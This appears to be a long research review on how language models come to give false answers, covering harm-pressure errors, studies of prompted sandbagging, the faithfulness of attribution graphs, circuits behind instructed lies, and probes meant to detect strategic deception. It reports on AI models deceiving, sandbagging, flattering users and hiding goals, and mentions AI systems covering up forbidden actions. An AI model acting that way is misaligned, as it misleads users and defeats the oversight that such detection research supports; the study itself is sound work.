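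The name "refuse and redirect" also needs some caution, because it is based on the texts that activate the feature most. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) later showed that such texts can reveal little about a feature's effects. Two features both seemed to represent the colour green, but suppressing only one of them changed a model's answer about the colour of grass. The other was about numerical colour codes. When an AI model used only the texts to try to pick out the influential feature in ten groups of similar-looking features, it scored 0.457, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5. The steering results still show that the "refuse and redirect" feature affects these answers, even if another description would fit it better.

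### Is the model withholding the answer?

Goel and colleagues describe the behaviour as withholding and investigate whether it is strategic. If the model were using its knowledge to mislead a dangerous user, it would pick the wrong option nearly every time. Instead, it got 62 out of 129 right, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The most natural interpretation is that refusal features interfere with retrieval, making the model's choice between options haphazard.

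The argument is weaker against the possibility that the model follows a policy of revealing nothing about the answer. On two-option questions, a well-designed policy of this kind would produce near-chance accuracy, because anyone who noticed that a model was always wrong could infer the right answer.

The model might also reach this overall accuracy by deliberately choosing the wrong option on the 67 questions where the true answer looks dangerous and answering the other 62 normally. Researchers could test for this selective policy by asking each question many times, with the options in both orders. A policy should produce the same choice almost every time, while haphazard retrieval should produce a mixture. But a consistent choice would not prove a policy, since interference that always affects the more harmful option would also produce one.

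Studies of models told to do badly show directly that a model can follow that instruction and score low without falling below chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, gave three small open models questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. When told to underperform, no model fell significantly below chance in any of four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Yet two of the models could avoid right answers. When told to choose the least likely answer, Qwen-2.5-7B scored as low as 2.4% and Phi-3.5-mini as low as 3%.

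The third model, Llama-3-8B, did comply with that instruction, mainly by favouring certain letters. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options and found that the model still chose "E" about half the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was "E" and 4.3% when it was "A". With two options, always choosing the same letter would give about 50% accuracy if the right answers were evenly divided between the letters. Letter preference alone probably does not explain Claude's errors, because it would not make accuracy rise to 81% when the wrong option appears more harmful. But the Llama result shows that we cannot infer how a model chooses its answers from its score.

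The circuit is better evidence than the score. A mechanism for hiding the truth should respond to whatever represents the truth in the model, as the letter-specific neurons did in the models trained to sandbag. The "refuse and redirect" feature hardly interacts with the "correct answer" features. It responds to harm, and the model gives a false answer when the option this feature draws attention away from happens to be true. Goel and colleagues found no intermediate step that represents a plan to deceive the user, although their features do not capture everything that affects the attention heads.

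The term "sandbagging" has a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that in the paper that coined it, the model had instructions to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information. Its wrong answers therefore show that it could follow such an instruction, but not whether it would lie without one. Claude's errors are more surprising because it had no such instruction, but that doesn't make them strategic.

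The behavioural evidence of misleading answers is stronger in free text. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice. More capable models do this better. Writing a plausible but useless answer takes more than failing to retrieve the right one, so the mechanism behind harm pressure probably does not explain this behaviour.

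### Where the interference may come from

The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Post-training must therefore have either created the interference or extended an existing mechanism to these prompts, and Goel and colleagues do not know which.

The heads were probably not specialised for multiple choice. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the answer selection head on a wide range of text, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find content the model has marked as relevant and copy it forward, whether an answer, a sentiment label or the name of a speaker in a dialogue. Different features mark relevance in each case, but the head's key weights map them to similar vectors. This is Luger and colleagues' best guess, since they looked at only a handful of examples in detail.

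If Goel and colleagues are right, the "refuse and redirect" feature interferes with a general way of retrieving relevant content. This could be useful in ordinary conversation, for example by keeping an assistant that declines a harmful request from copying the harmful parts into its reply. They found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms and the model told them to see a doctor, and when a user wanted a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. In a two-option question, the only alternative to the right answer is the wrong one, so redirecting could produce a falsehood as a side effect.

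Epifantsev and colleagues did not find a similar effect when they gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. The models were about as accurate on questions they would refuse in open-ended form as on questions they would answer. Removing the refusal direction from Llama's activations barely changed the probabilities of the answer letters, whereas suppressing one refusal feature in Claude nearly doubled its accuracy. Unlike the prompts given to Claude, these dangerous questions did not include a user's stated harmful purpose, and the refusal signal hardly formed. Adding such statements to the same questions would show whether harm pressure exists in these open models too.

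## How far can an attribution graph be trusted to show two rival pathways?

The accounts of the word puzzle, the bleach advertisement and the unknown Michael Batkin all rest on attribution graphs. Each graph describes a replacement model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the replacement model reaches the same answer as Claude by a different route, its graph may show two rival pathways where Claude has one mechanism, or omit a rival pathway that Claude has.

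### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in place of Claude's MLP blocks. Error nodes in the attribution graph make up for what these features miss. They can raise or lower a logit like any other node, but nobody can interpret them. The graph also takes Claude's attention patterns as given and contains only features that were active on the prompt.

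The researchers then simplify the graph by pruning the nodes and arrows that contributed little to the output, sorting the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings, and labeling each group. A label can stress the wrong aspect of a feature. In the Dallas example, one of the Texas features responds to text about Texas law and government, a topic that had little to do with the answer "Austin". Likewise, a "harmful request" feature could be contributing information about something other than harm on a particular prompt.

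Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample. These cases are the successes of a method that gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Claude wrote rhyming poems, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of them. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

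Such cases can prove that rival pathways occur, but not how often, and a graph without a rival is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose that the method reveals a real rival one time in four and never reports a false one. If we start out thinking a rival is 50% likely, a graph without one lowers that only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about safety audits. They think their method would very likely miss important computations, so failing to find a problem should reassure us only a little.

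### The right output by the wrong route

A replacement model is mechanistically unfaithful if it gives the right output through steps that the original does not use. As an invented example, take a model that refuses only when a message both names a dangerous substance (s = 1) and asks for instructions (r = 1). It computes

refusal signal = max(0, s + r − 1)

Suppose every message in the transcoder's training texts that names such a substance also asks for instructions. The transcoder can then match the model perfectly on those texts with a simpler rule, in which the refusal signal equals s. Its graph has an arrow from the substance to the refusal and no error. This graph implies that suppressing the request for instructions would change nothing, but in the real model it would stop the refusal.

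If a user asks about the history of the substance, s is 1 and r is 0. The model's refusal signal is 0 but the transcoder's is 1, so an error node supplies −1. The graph then contains a push towards refusal and an unidentified term that cancels it. This looks like two competing pathways, although the real model had no tendency to refuse.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with raising this problem and describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching. It trains the transcoder to match both the model's outputs and how they respond to small changes in the input. In the example, the model's signal falls when r falls but the transcoder's does not, so this training would penalise the shortcut.

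A transcoder can have a low error and still be unfaithful. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes tests on a network whose true features the researchers knew. The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. The vectors were similar, and more so than the SAE's (0.465), but the mismatch is large enough that an attribution graph built on them could show a wrong route.

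*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how closely a transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs from how well the whole replacement model predicts what the original would write. Transcoders fell within the range of simplified versions of the model's own neurons on the first measure, but were substantially worse than any of them on the second.

### Which interventions are real tests

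*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that researchers can check a graph partly independently of the replacement model by intervening in the original model. The features come from the transcoder, but researchers measure the effect in the original model's output. If the transcoder misdescribed the original model, it would tend to predict effects that never appear.

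How independently an intervention tests the graph depends on which features the researchers measure. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they choose an intervention layer and fix the activations before it at values that include only the direct effects of the change. Features before that layer must therefore respond as the graph's direct arrows predict, so their agreement is trivial. After that layer, the activations are not fixed and the prediction can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or the graph may show a chain of several steps that does not exist in Claude.

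This artefact does not affect changes in what the model writes. In the puzzle case, the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature, which raised both the probability of "I" and the activity of the "harmful request" features. The higher probability of "I" is stronger evidence, because the rise in the "harmful request" features may come partly from the method. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

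If a refusal feature writes a vector that raises the logit of "I", adding that vector will tend to make "I" more likely whatever circuit the model normally uses, so the changed output is weak evidence about that circuit. The switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" in the Dallas example is stronger evidence, because Claude apparently supplied the step from the state to its capital. But the graph for the original prompt contains both direct arrows from Texas features to "Austin" and a longer route through features for saying "Austin", and we can't tell from the changed answer how much each route contributed.

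*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried to reproduce Claude's poetry findings in small open models, warns that a similar intervention effect does not establish a similar circuit. In Claude, features for candidate rhymes were active at the line break, before the next line began, and steering them there changed that line's last word. The paper reports a similar effect in the small models, but none of its probes recovered the planned words at the line break. The conclusion also depended on how features were chosen. A search by similarity between output vectors found features close to the moment of writing the word, while attribution found planning features.

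### Reading rivalry from the arrows

Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways running in parallel on almost every prompt, some cooperating and some competing. On the question about Michael Jordan, one pathway promoted "basketball" and another promoted sports in general. Parallel pathways are therefore poor evidence of anything specific to safety, even when one promotes a refusal.

A negative arrow also does not necessarily come from a rival pathway. Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that are active just before a particular word and lower that word's logit. For example, one feature lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely answer. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role.

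Other negative arrows may come from feature splitting, in which training divides one concept among several narrower features. Suppose a model's tendency to give instructions adds 3 to the logit of "To" for ordinary requests, but only 1 for requests about weapons. A dictionary could describe the second case with a general feature that adds 3 and a weapons feature that subtracts 2. The graph would show two opposing influences, even though the model had only computed a smaller increase.

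Two labelled groups can even be two descriptions of a single quantity. Let h be a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how harmful a request is, and let 4h − 2 be the lead of "I" over "To". A transcoder could represent this with a "harmful" feature of strength h and a "harmless" feature of strength 1 − h, each with a weight of 2:

2h − 2(1 − h) = 4h − 2

At h = 0.6, the graph shows a refusal pathway with a strength of 1.2 and an opposing compliance pathway with a strength of 0.8, but the model has only one estimate, a little above the middle of its range. Both features act directly on the logits, so suppressing either would move them as predicted, and we could not use the result to decide which description is right. Comparing many prompts would be more useful. If one pathway always weakens when the other strengthens, they are probably one mechanism, while prompts on which both are strong would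 suggest two. In the puzzle case, the two pathways took their input from different parts of the text, which makes a single mechanism less likely.

A missing arrow is just as hard to interpret. The graph includes only active features, so if one pathway completely suppresses another, the suppressed pathway does not appear. If a "can't answer" feature is fully off when the user asks about Michael Jordan, researchers have to find it using another prompt, such as the one about Batkin. These graphs therefore reveal partial inhibition better than complete inhibition. Pruning may also remove a weak rival pathway.

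Inhibition can also work through attention. In the puzzle case, switching off the "new sentence" features had opposite effects depending on whether attention was frozen. A standard graph of one of Claude's wrong multiple-choice answers could trace the wrong letter being copied forward, but it could not show why the attention head attended to that letter. The later method of Kamath and colleagues recovers some of these attention connections, and this kind of analysis led Goel and colleagues to the "refuse and redirect" feature. But the newer method still depends on learned features and does not explain the effects of error terms.

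A pathway's strength in the graph is an imperfect guide to its importance. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Its goal was to satisfy the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and one of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model said "Chocolate". The pathway from the hidden-goal features was weak, and features for ordinary recipes promoted the answer more strongly. Yet steering against the hidden-goal features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak pathway can decide between two nearly tied answers, although steering against features is also a larger change than removing them.

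### Would neurons give different pathways?

Researchers turned to learned features because most single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests. If they are right, researchers can trace pathways between the model's own neurons, without a transcoder that might misdescribe the MLPs.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

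Part of the argument is about how to define a neuron's function. A neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore examines what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about the Gospel writer and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

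The interpretability company Goodfire reached similar conclusions about a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each forward pass, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really have unrelated roles.

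Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also from Goodfire, makes the bolder claim that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Superposition, the usual explanation for confusing neurons, is the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) had one main job, although Cammarata says the figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity one includes.

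These averages are less reassuring for studying rare conflicts. Telling the right passages from random text is easier than telling a dangerous request from a harmless one on the same subject. We also can't infer much from a 2.9% rise in loss about a refusal pathway that gives "I" a probability of 5% on an unusual prompt, because the pathway's contribution might lie among the weak activations. testingthewaters (2026) stresses the choice of prompts in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate bad behaviour in unexpected situations.

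Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, provide some direct evidence on safety tasks. They report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

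A graph of neurons could settle some questions about rivalry. If a "refuse" feature and a "comply" feature were the positive and negative activations of one neuron, they could never be active together at the same position, and the apparent rivals would be opposite ends of one scale. If they depended on separate neurons that were active together, the case for two pathways would be stronger. But researchers would still have to group the neurons, because a concept can involve many of them. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. MLP neurons also do not explain why attention heads attend where they do.

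### Anthropic's move away from full decomposition

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues already expected that cross-layer transcoders would not be the best long-term way to understand models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

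Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgent needs. Models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving tasks this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find the causes. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

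Investigating a single incident may not require a full decomposition of the model's computation. For a late refusal, it may be enough to know whether the model had represented the danger before it named the first ingredient. That requires a reliable measurement of this representation at each token, but not a complete map of how the model computed it.

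## What happens inside a model that lies on instruction?

When a model gives a false answer on instruction, the true answer may compete with the lie, feed into it, or play no part. Much of the circuit-level work on lying uses instructed lies, which are easy to produce and check.

### How a one-word lie takes shape

In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive the user and asked it for the capital of Australia in one word. The chat format inserts a few fixed template tokens between the question and the answer to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and position.

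At the question mark, late layers predicted "Canberra" with high confidence, although the instruction to lie came earlier in the prompt. The last layer replaced this prediction with the end-of-turn marker that the format requires. At a later template token, the late layers spread their predictions over New York, Sydney and Perth. At the final template token, the model predicted "Melbourne", the answer it gave.

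The truth and several lies were therefore readable in one forward pass, but at different positions. This is weaker evidence of competition than the puzzle case, where a refusal and a continuation were both candidates for the same next token. At the question mark, "Canberra" lost to a formatting marker, not to "Melbourne". Early predictions of the answer also appear when the model is honest.

Huan and colleagues then intervened on 200 questions. Setting MLP outputs at the template tokens to zero, five layers at a time, sharply reduced lying when the layers were among the first 15 or so, and the model began to tell the truth. The same intervention had little effect on honest answers. Blocking attention gave a more detailed picture:

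- Around layer 10, the template tokens take in information from the subject of the question, here "Australia".
- Around layers 11 and 12, they take in information from the words that ask for a lie.
- Around layer 13, the final token collects the result from the other template tokens.

An AI judge gave a convincing lie 9 points, gibberish 3 and the truth 0. Blocking attention can therefore lower the average score by making the model produce either more gibberish or more truthful answers.

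To find the heads that mattered most, the researchers repeatedly removed whichever head reduced lying furthest in combination with those already removed. They compared two error rates:

ordinary error = 1 − P(correct answer)

lying = 1 − P(correct answer, when told to lie)

Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the level of ordinary error on questions where ordinary error was below 10% and lying had been above 90%. Removing 20 heads led a model that had described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans to call him the founder of Amazon. Single-head and attention-blocking tests on Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, at somewhat later layers.

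These heads are clearly necessary for the lie, but they may not construct it. If they only carry the instruction to lie, removing them makes the model treat the prompt as an ordinary question and answer it correctly. It would do so whether or not it still represents the truth while lying. Huan and colleagues also conclude that using the template tokens as a scratchpad is unique to lying, but they compared lying only with answering directly. An instruction to change the answer in some harmless way would be a better control.

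### What remains decodable under an instruction to lie

A model can answer an open question falsely without knowing the truth. If asked for the capital of Australia, for example, it can name almost any city and be wrong. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so a model can be consistently wrong on such questions only by using information about the truth.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On simple statements, the deceptive instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 97% to 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. That score alone shows that information about the truth shaped the answers. Gemma-2-2B fell to 49%, which a model could reach by ignoring the truth. Mistral-7B hardly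 lied, scoring 92%.

The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the answer the instruction called for. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, whichever instruction the model had received.

SAE features, by contrast, changed a great deal. In Llama, the average features under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral instructions stayed close (cosine similarity above 0.95). One layer-16 feature was active almost only under truthful instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same layers to be critical in their experiments on the same model. However, the divergence may partly reflect the instruction itself, because the prompts also differed in wording.

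Long and colleagues infer from the probes that "the model's factual signal is preserved" and that later layers shift the logits toward the opposite word. They acknowledge that probes cannot prove this, and they ran no causal tests.

If a probe can recover the truth while a model lies on instruction, that does not by itself show that the model keeps a separate record of the truth. When a model is told to lie about whether a statement is true, the instructed answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts that answer also predicts the truth once we reverse its sign. We could recover the truth in the same way from a consistent liar's spoken answers, and this would not show that the liar had kept a separate record of it. A single probe that predicted the instructed answer under both honest and deceptive instructions would have to change its output for the same statement when the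 instruction changed, so it would be tracking the answer rather than the truth.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated the truth from the required answer in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies, where the truth and the required answer are the same, scored an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals. It ranked them almost perfectly backwards, as a probe of the answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same final-layer activations.

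The second probe must have used more than the answer and the user's role. The truth matches the answer when the user is an ally and is the opposite of the answer when the user is a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role can express that rule. So the model can still represent the truth at the position where it gives a false answer.

The prompt states the bit, though, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore also ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie, the probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. The models lied less reliably in this version. In one repeat, they lied on only 55% of trials with rivals.

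A surviving representation may also have little influence on the model's answers. When Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Override, blocked retrieval or no truthful rival

These findings leave three possible structures, which make different predictions for the Australian example.

| Structure | What happens to "Canberra" | Likely effect of removing the truth signal |
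|---|---|---|
| Truth computed, then overridden | It gains support, and later components outweigh or reverse it | The lies change |
| Truth retrieval blocked | The model stores the fact, but it does not reach the answer position | Little change |
| No truthful rival | The model never computes it | No change |

For true-or-false questions, the evidence favours some form of override. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from false to true statements in Llama-3.1-8B, once under an honest instruction and once under instructions to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel when true and false statements first separated. They began to diverge at about layer 9 and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The researchers measured this rotation as the largest drop in cosine similarity from a layer in the first half of the network to one in the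 second half, on a scale from 0 to 2. The drop averaged 1.45 across prompts that told the model to lie.

Yang and colleagues also copied average activations from lying runs into honest ones, a few attention heads at a time. The most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15. Copying their activations moved the model's answers towards lying and rotated the truth direction, while copying those of random heads did almost nothing. They conclude only that the rotation and the behaviour have a common cause.

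*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found an override in a related setting, where the prompt contains examples with wrong labels. Predictions read from middle layers were more accurate than the final ones, and removing five late attention heads that copy the wrong labels closed a significant part of the accuracy gap. The paper argues that a correct answer in the logit lens is stronger evidence than a correct answer from a probe, because the lens reads a direction that the model later uses to choose a token. But in GPT-2, *Rift* (2026) used the lens to recover the truth from intermediate layers for only 5–15% of deceptive prompts, perhaps because that model's middle layers do not suit the final scoring step.

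The word "overridden" can also suggest that the truth and the lie compete inside the model, when they may not. To answer a true-or-false question wrongly, a model can work out the right answer and reverse it, so that the lie depends on the truth signal. Removing that signal could distinguish the two cases. If the signal competes with the lie, the model should lie more often without it. If the lie depends on the signal, the answers should become haphazard, with accuracy near 50%.

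Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on Gemma-2-9B, using Long and colleagues' deceptive instruction. A truth direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, although only 40% of the model's answers were correct. The model answered "True" to 89% of the statements. If half of the statements were true, it lied about nearly all the false ones but only about a fifth of the true ones.

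The researchers then removed 16 SAE features that were aligned with the truth direction and also influenced the output. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, further below 50%, as we would expect if the features had been making the model less likely to lie. But 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", so the features may just make the model more likely to answer "True". Removing them did not uncover a suppressed honest answer.

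The clearest evidence for blocked retrieval comes from the harm-pressure experiments, where a refusal feature keeps attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku from selecting the right option. The evidence in instructed lies is indirect. "Canberra" was readable at the question mark in Llama, so the model had recalled the fact by then, but the later predictions that Huan and colleagues report are all lies. The fact may never have reached the answer position, or it may have reached it and been outweighed by the lie. Checking whether the heads that deliver "Canberra" in honest answers still do so during a lie would help distinguish these possibilities.

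A falsehood with no competing truthful answer inside the model is most plausible for open questions and for role-play, since a model playing a conspiracy theorist, for example, can continue the character's speech without retrieving the facts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lie-detection probes respond to reality or to the character's beliefs, using 8,916 responses from three models in such roles. It concludes that current probes are far from reliable. A probe's failure to flag a falsehood in role-play is therefore weak evidence that the model did not represent the truth.

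### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), an earlier study of a 70-billion-parameter model, measured how much each layer's attention output directly changed the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits. Layers before 40 contributed little, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most. The study infers that the model processes the truth and the instruction to lie before layer 40, and that later layers mostly write out the result. This roughly matches the mid-network location found in the smaller models.

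*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) mainly studies sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they wrote to the residual stream in sycophantic and non-sycophantic contexts, then did the same for true and false statements. The two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads. In the seven models tested on instructed lying, the overlap between lying and sycophancy ranged from 25% to 74%.

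Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed (69% to 70%). This suggests that in sycophancy these heads work against the false answer. Huan and colleagues, however, found that removing the heads they selected reduced lying. The two sets may partly overlap, but a head that matters for both behaviours need not have the same effect on each.

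Pandey describes the model as registering an error and agreeing anyway. But the evidence for a distinct middle-layer override is weaker in larger models. The override's signature on a logit-lens measure fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to 0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Other interventions on the shared heads still changed the 70-billion-parameter models' behaviour, and Pandey suggests that larger models spread the computation over more redundant components. Clear evidence that an early true answer competes with a later false one in a small model may therefore not generalise to large models.

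Reasoning models can work out the truth in writing before they lie. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave such models moral questions and told them to answer as truth-tellers, liars or bullshitters. They nearly always wrote the fewest reasoning tokens when told to be truthful. When told to lie, a Gemma model sometimes checked that its chosen option was false before giving it.

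The extra tokens may also come from a conflict between the instruction to lie and the models' training in honesty. The study suggests that models may need extra reasoning to reconcile the two, and some traces include speculation that the instruction was a test of safety guidelines. Such a conflict would unfold over many forward passes.

### Instructed lies and strategic lies

A model that lies because it was told to is doing what the user asked, so the circuits above may be for carrying out a task. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reading. They described Alice and Bob facing each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left, and asked the model which side Bob sees it on. The direction that separates left from right rotated by 1.40, close to the 1.45 by which the truth direction rotated when the model lied. Both tasks require the model to convert an answer into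 its opposite, but the left-right task doesn't involve deception.

The same team tested lies that the prompt encouraged but didn't request. In one case the model played a Volkswagen salesman, and a customer asked whether a rigged emissions test had been an accident. The truth direction rotated here too. A three-way classifier trained on instructed lies was 90% accurate on new instructed examples and 68% accurate on these role-plays, compared with 33% for chance. The two kinds of lie evidently share some structure. But the prompts still gave the model a motive to lie. The salesman prompt, for example, told it to do whatever it could to make the sale.

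Other comparisons also give mixed results. Jayabahu found an apparent difference between reward-trained and instructed lying in Llama-3.1-8B, but in other models it disappeared at the answer position once both versions lied equally reliably. Jayabahu treats this as a failure to replicate the difference, not as proof that the mechanisms are the same. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred to the other four, but worked poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where the model had been told to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them.

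Studying the circuits behind unprompted strategic lies requires settings where the model decides to lie on its own. *The Point of No Return* (2026) offers a method for this. It finds the sentence in a model's reasoning where the model commits to deceiving, then compares that branch with an honest one. To test individual attention heads, it copies their activations from the honest branch and measures how much less probable the committing sentence becomes. Applying both this method and Huan and colleagues' head removal to the same model would show whether the heads needed for an instructed lie also matter when the model chooses to deceive.

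## Can probes and features detect strategic lying?

When researchers tell a model to lie, they know which of its answers are lies, but they have no such labels for strategic lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses "strategic deception" to mean systematic attempts by an AI system to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might deny having a hidden goal, and an honest model could give the same denial. To tell the two apart, researchers use probes or SAE features to look for signs of the falsehood in the model's activations.

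### How a falsehood probe works

Researchers start with transcripts that they have labelled as honest or as containing a falsehood. They run the model over each one and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe is linear and computes a score

s = w·h + b

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only w and b, to minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−ys))

where y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 for an honest statement.

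Using a probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, which researchers usually set at the score that only 1% of ordinary honest text exceeds. Recall is the share of lies that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest statements that the probe doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest statement. A probe can therefore have a respectable AUC and still miss nearly every lie if a threshold chosen on one kind of text is too high for another.

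### Linear probes on harder tests

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a linear probe for deception with a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the method averages the probe's score over a whole response. With a corrected threshold, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

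The training data may also limit this probe. The data consists of factual sentences, each cut off five words before its end, that follow a system prompt encouraging either honesty or deception. Many of the fragments are not yet true or false, so the probe may partly learn to detect the system prompt's instruction.

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of tests that vary the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were near chance in many of its settings. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai investigated why. They trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on other datasets and tested them on four of the benchmark's sets. The table gives AUCs for a linear probe at two depths. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same test set, using activations from a follow-up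 question at the deeper layer.

| Test set | What the lie is | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | A wrong option on a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

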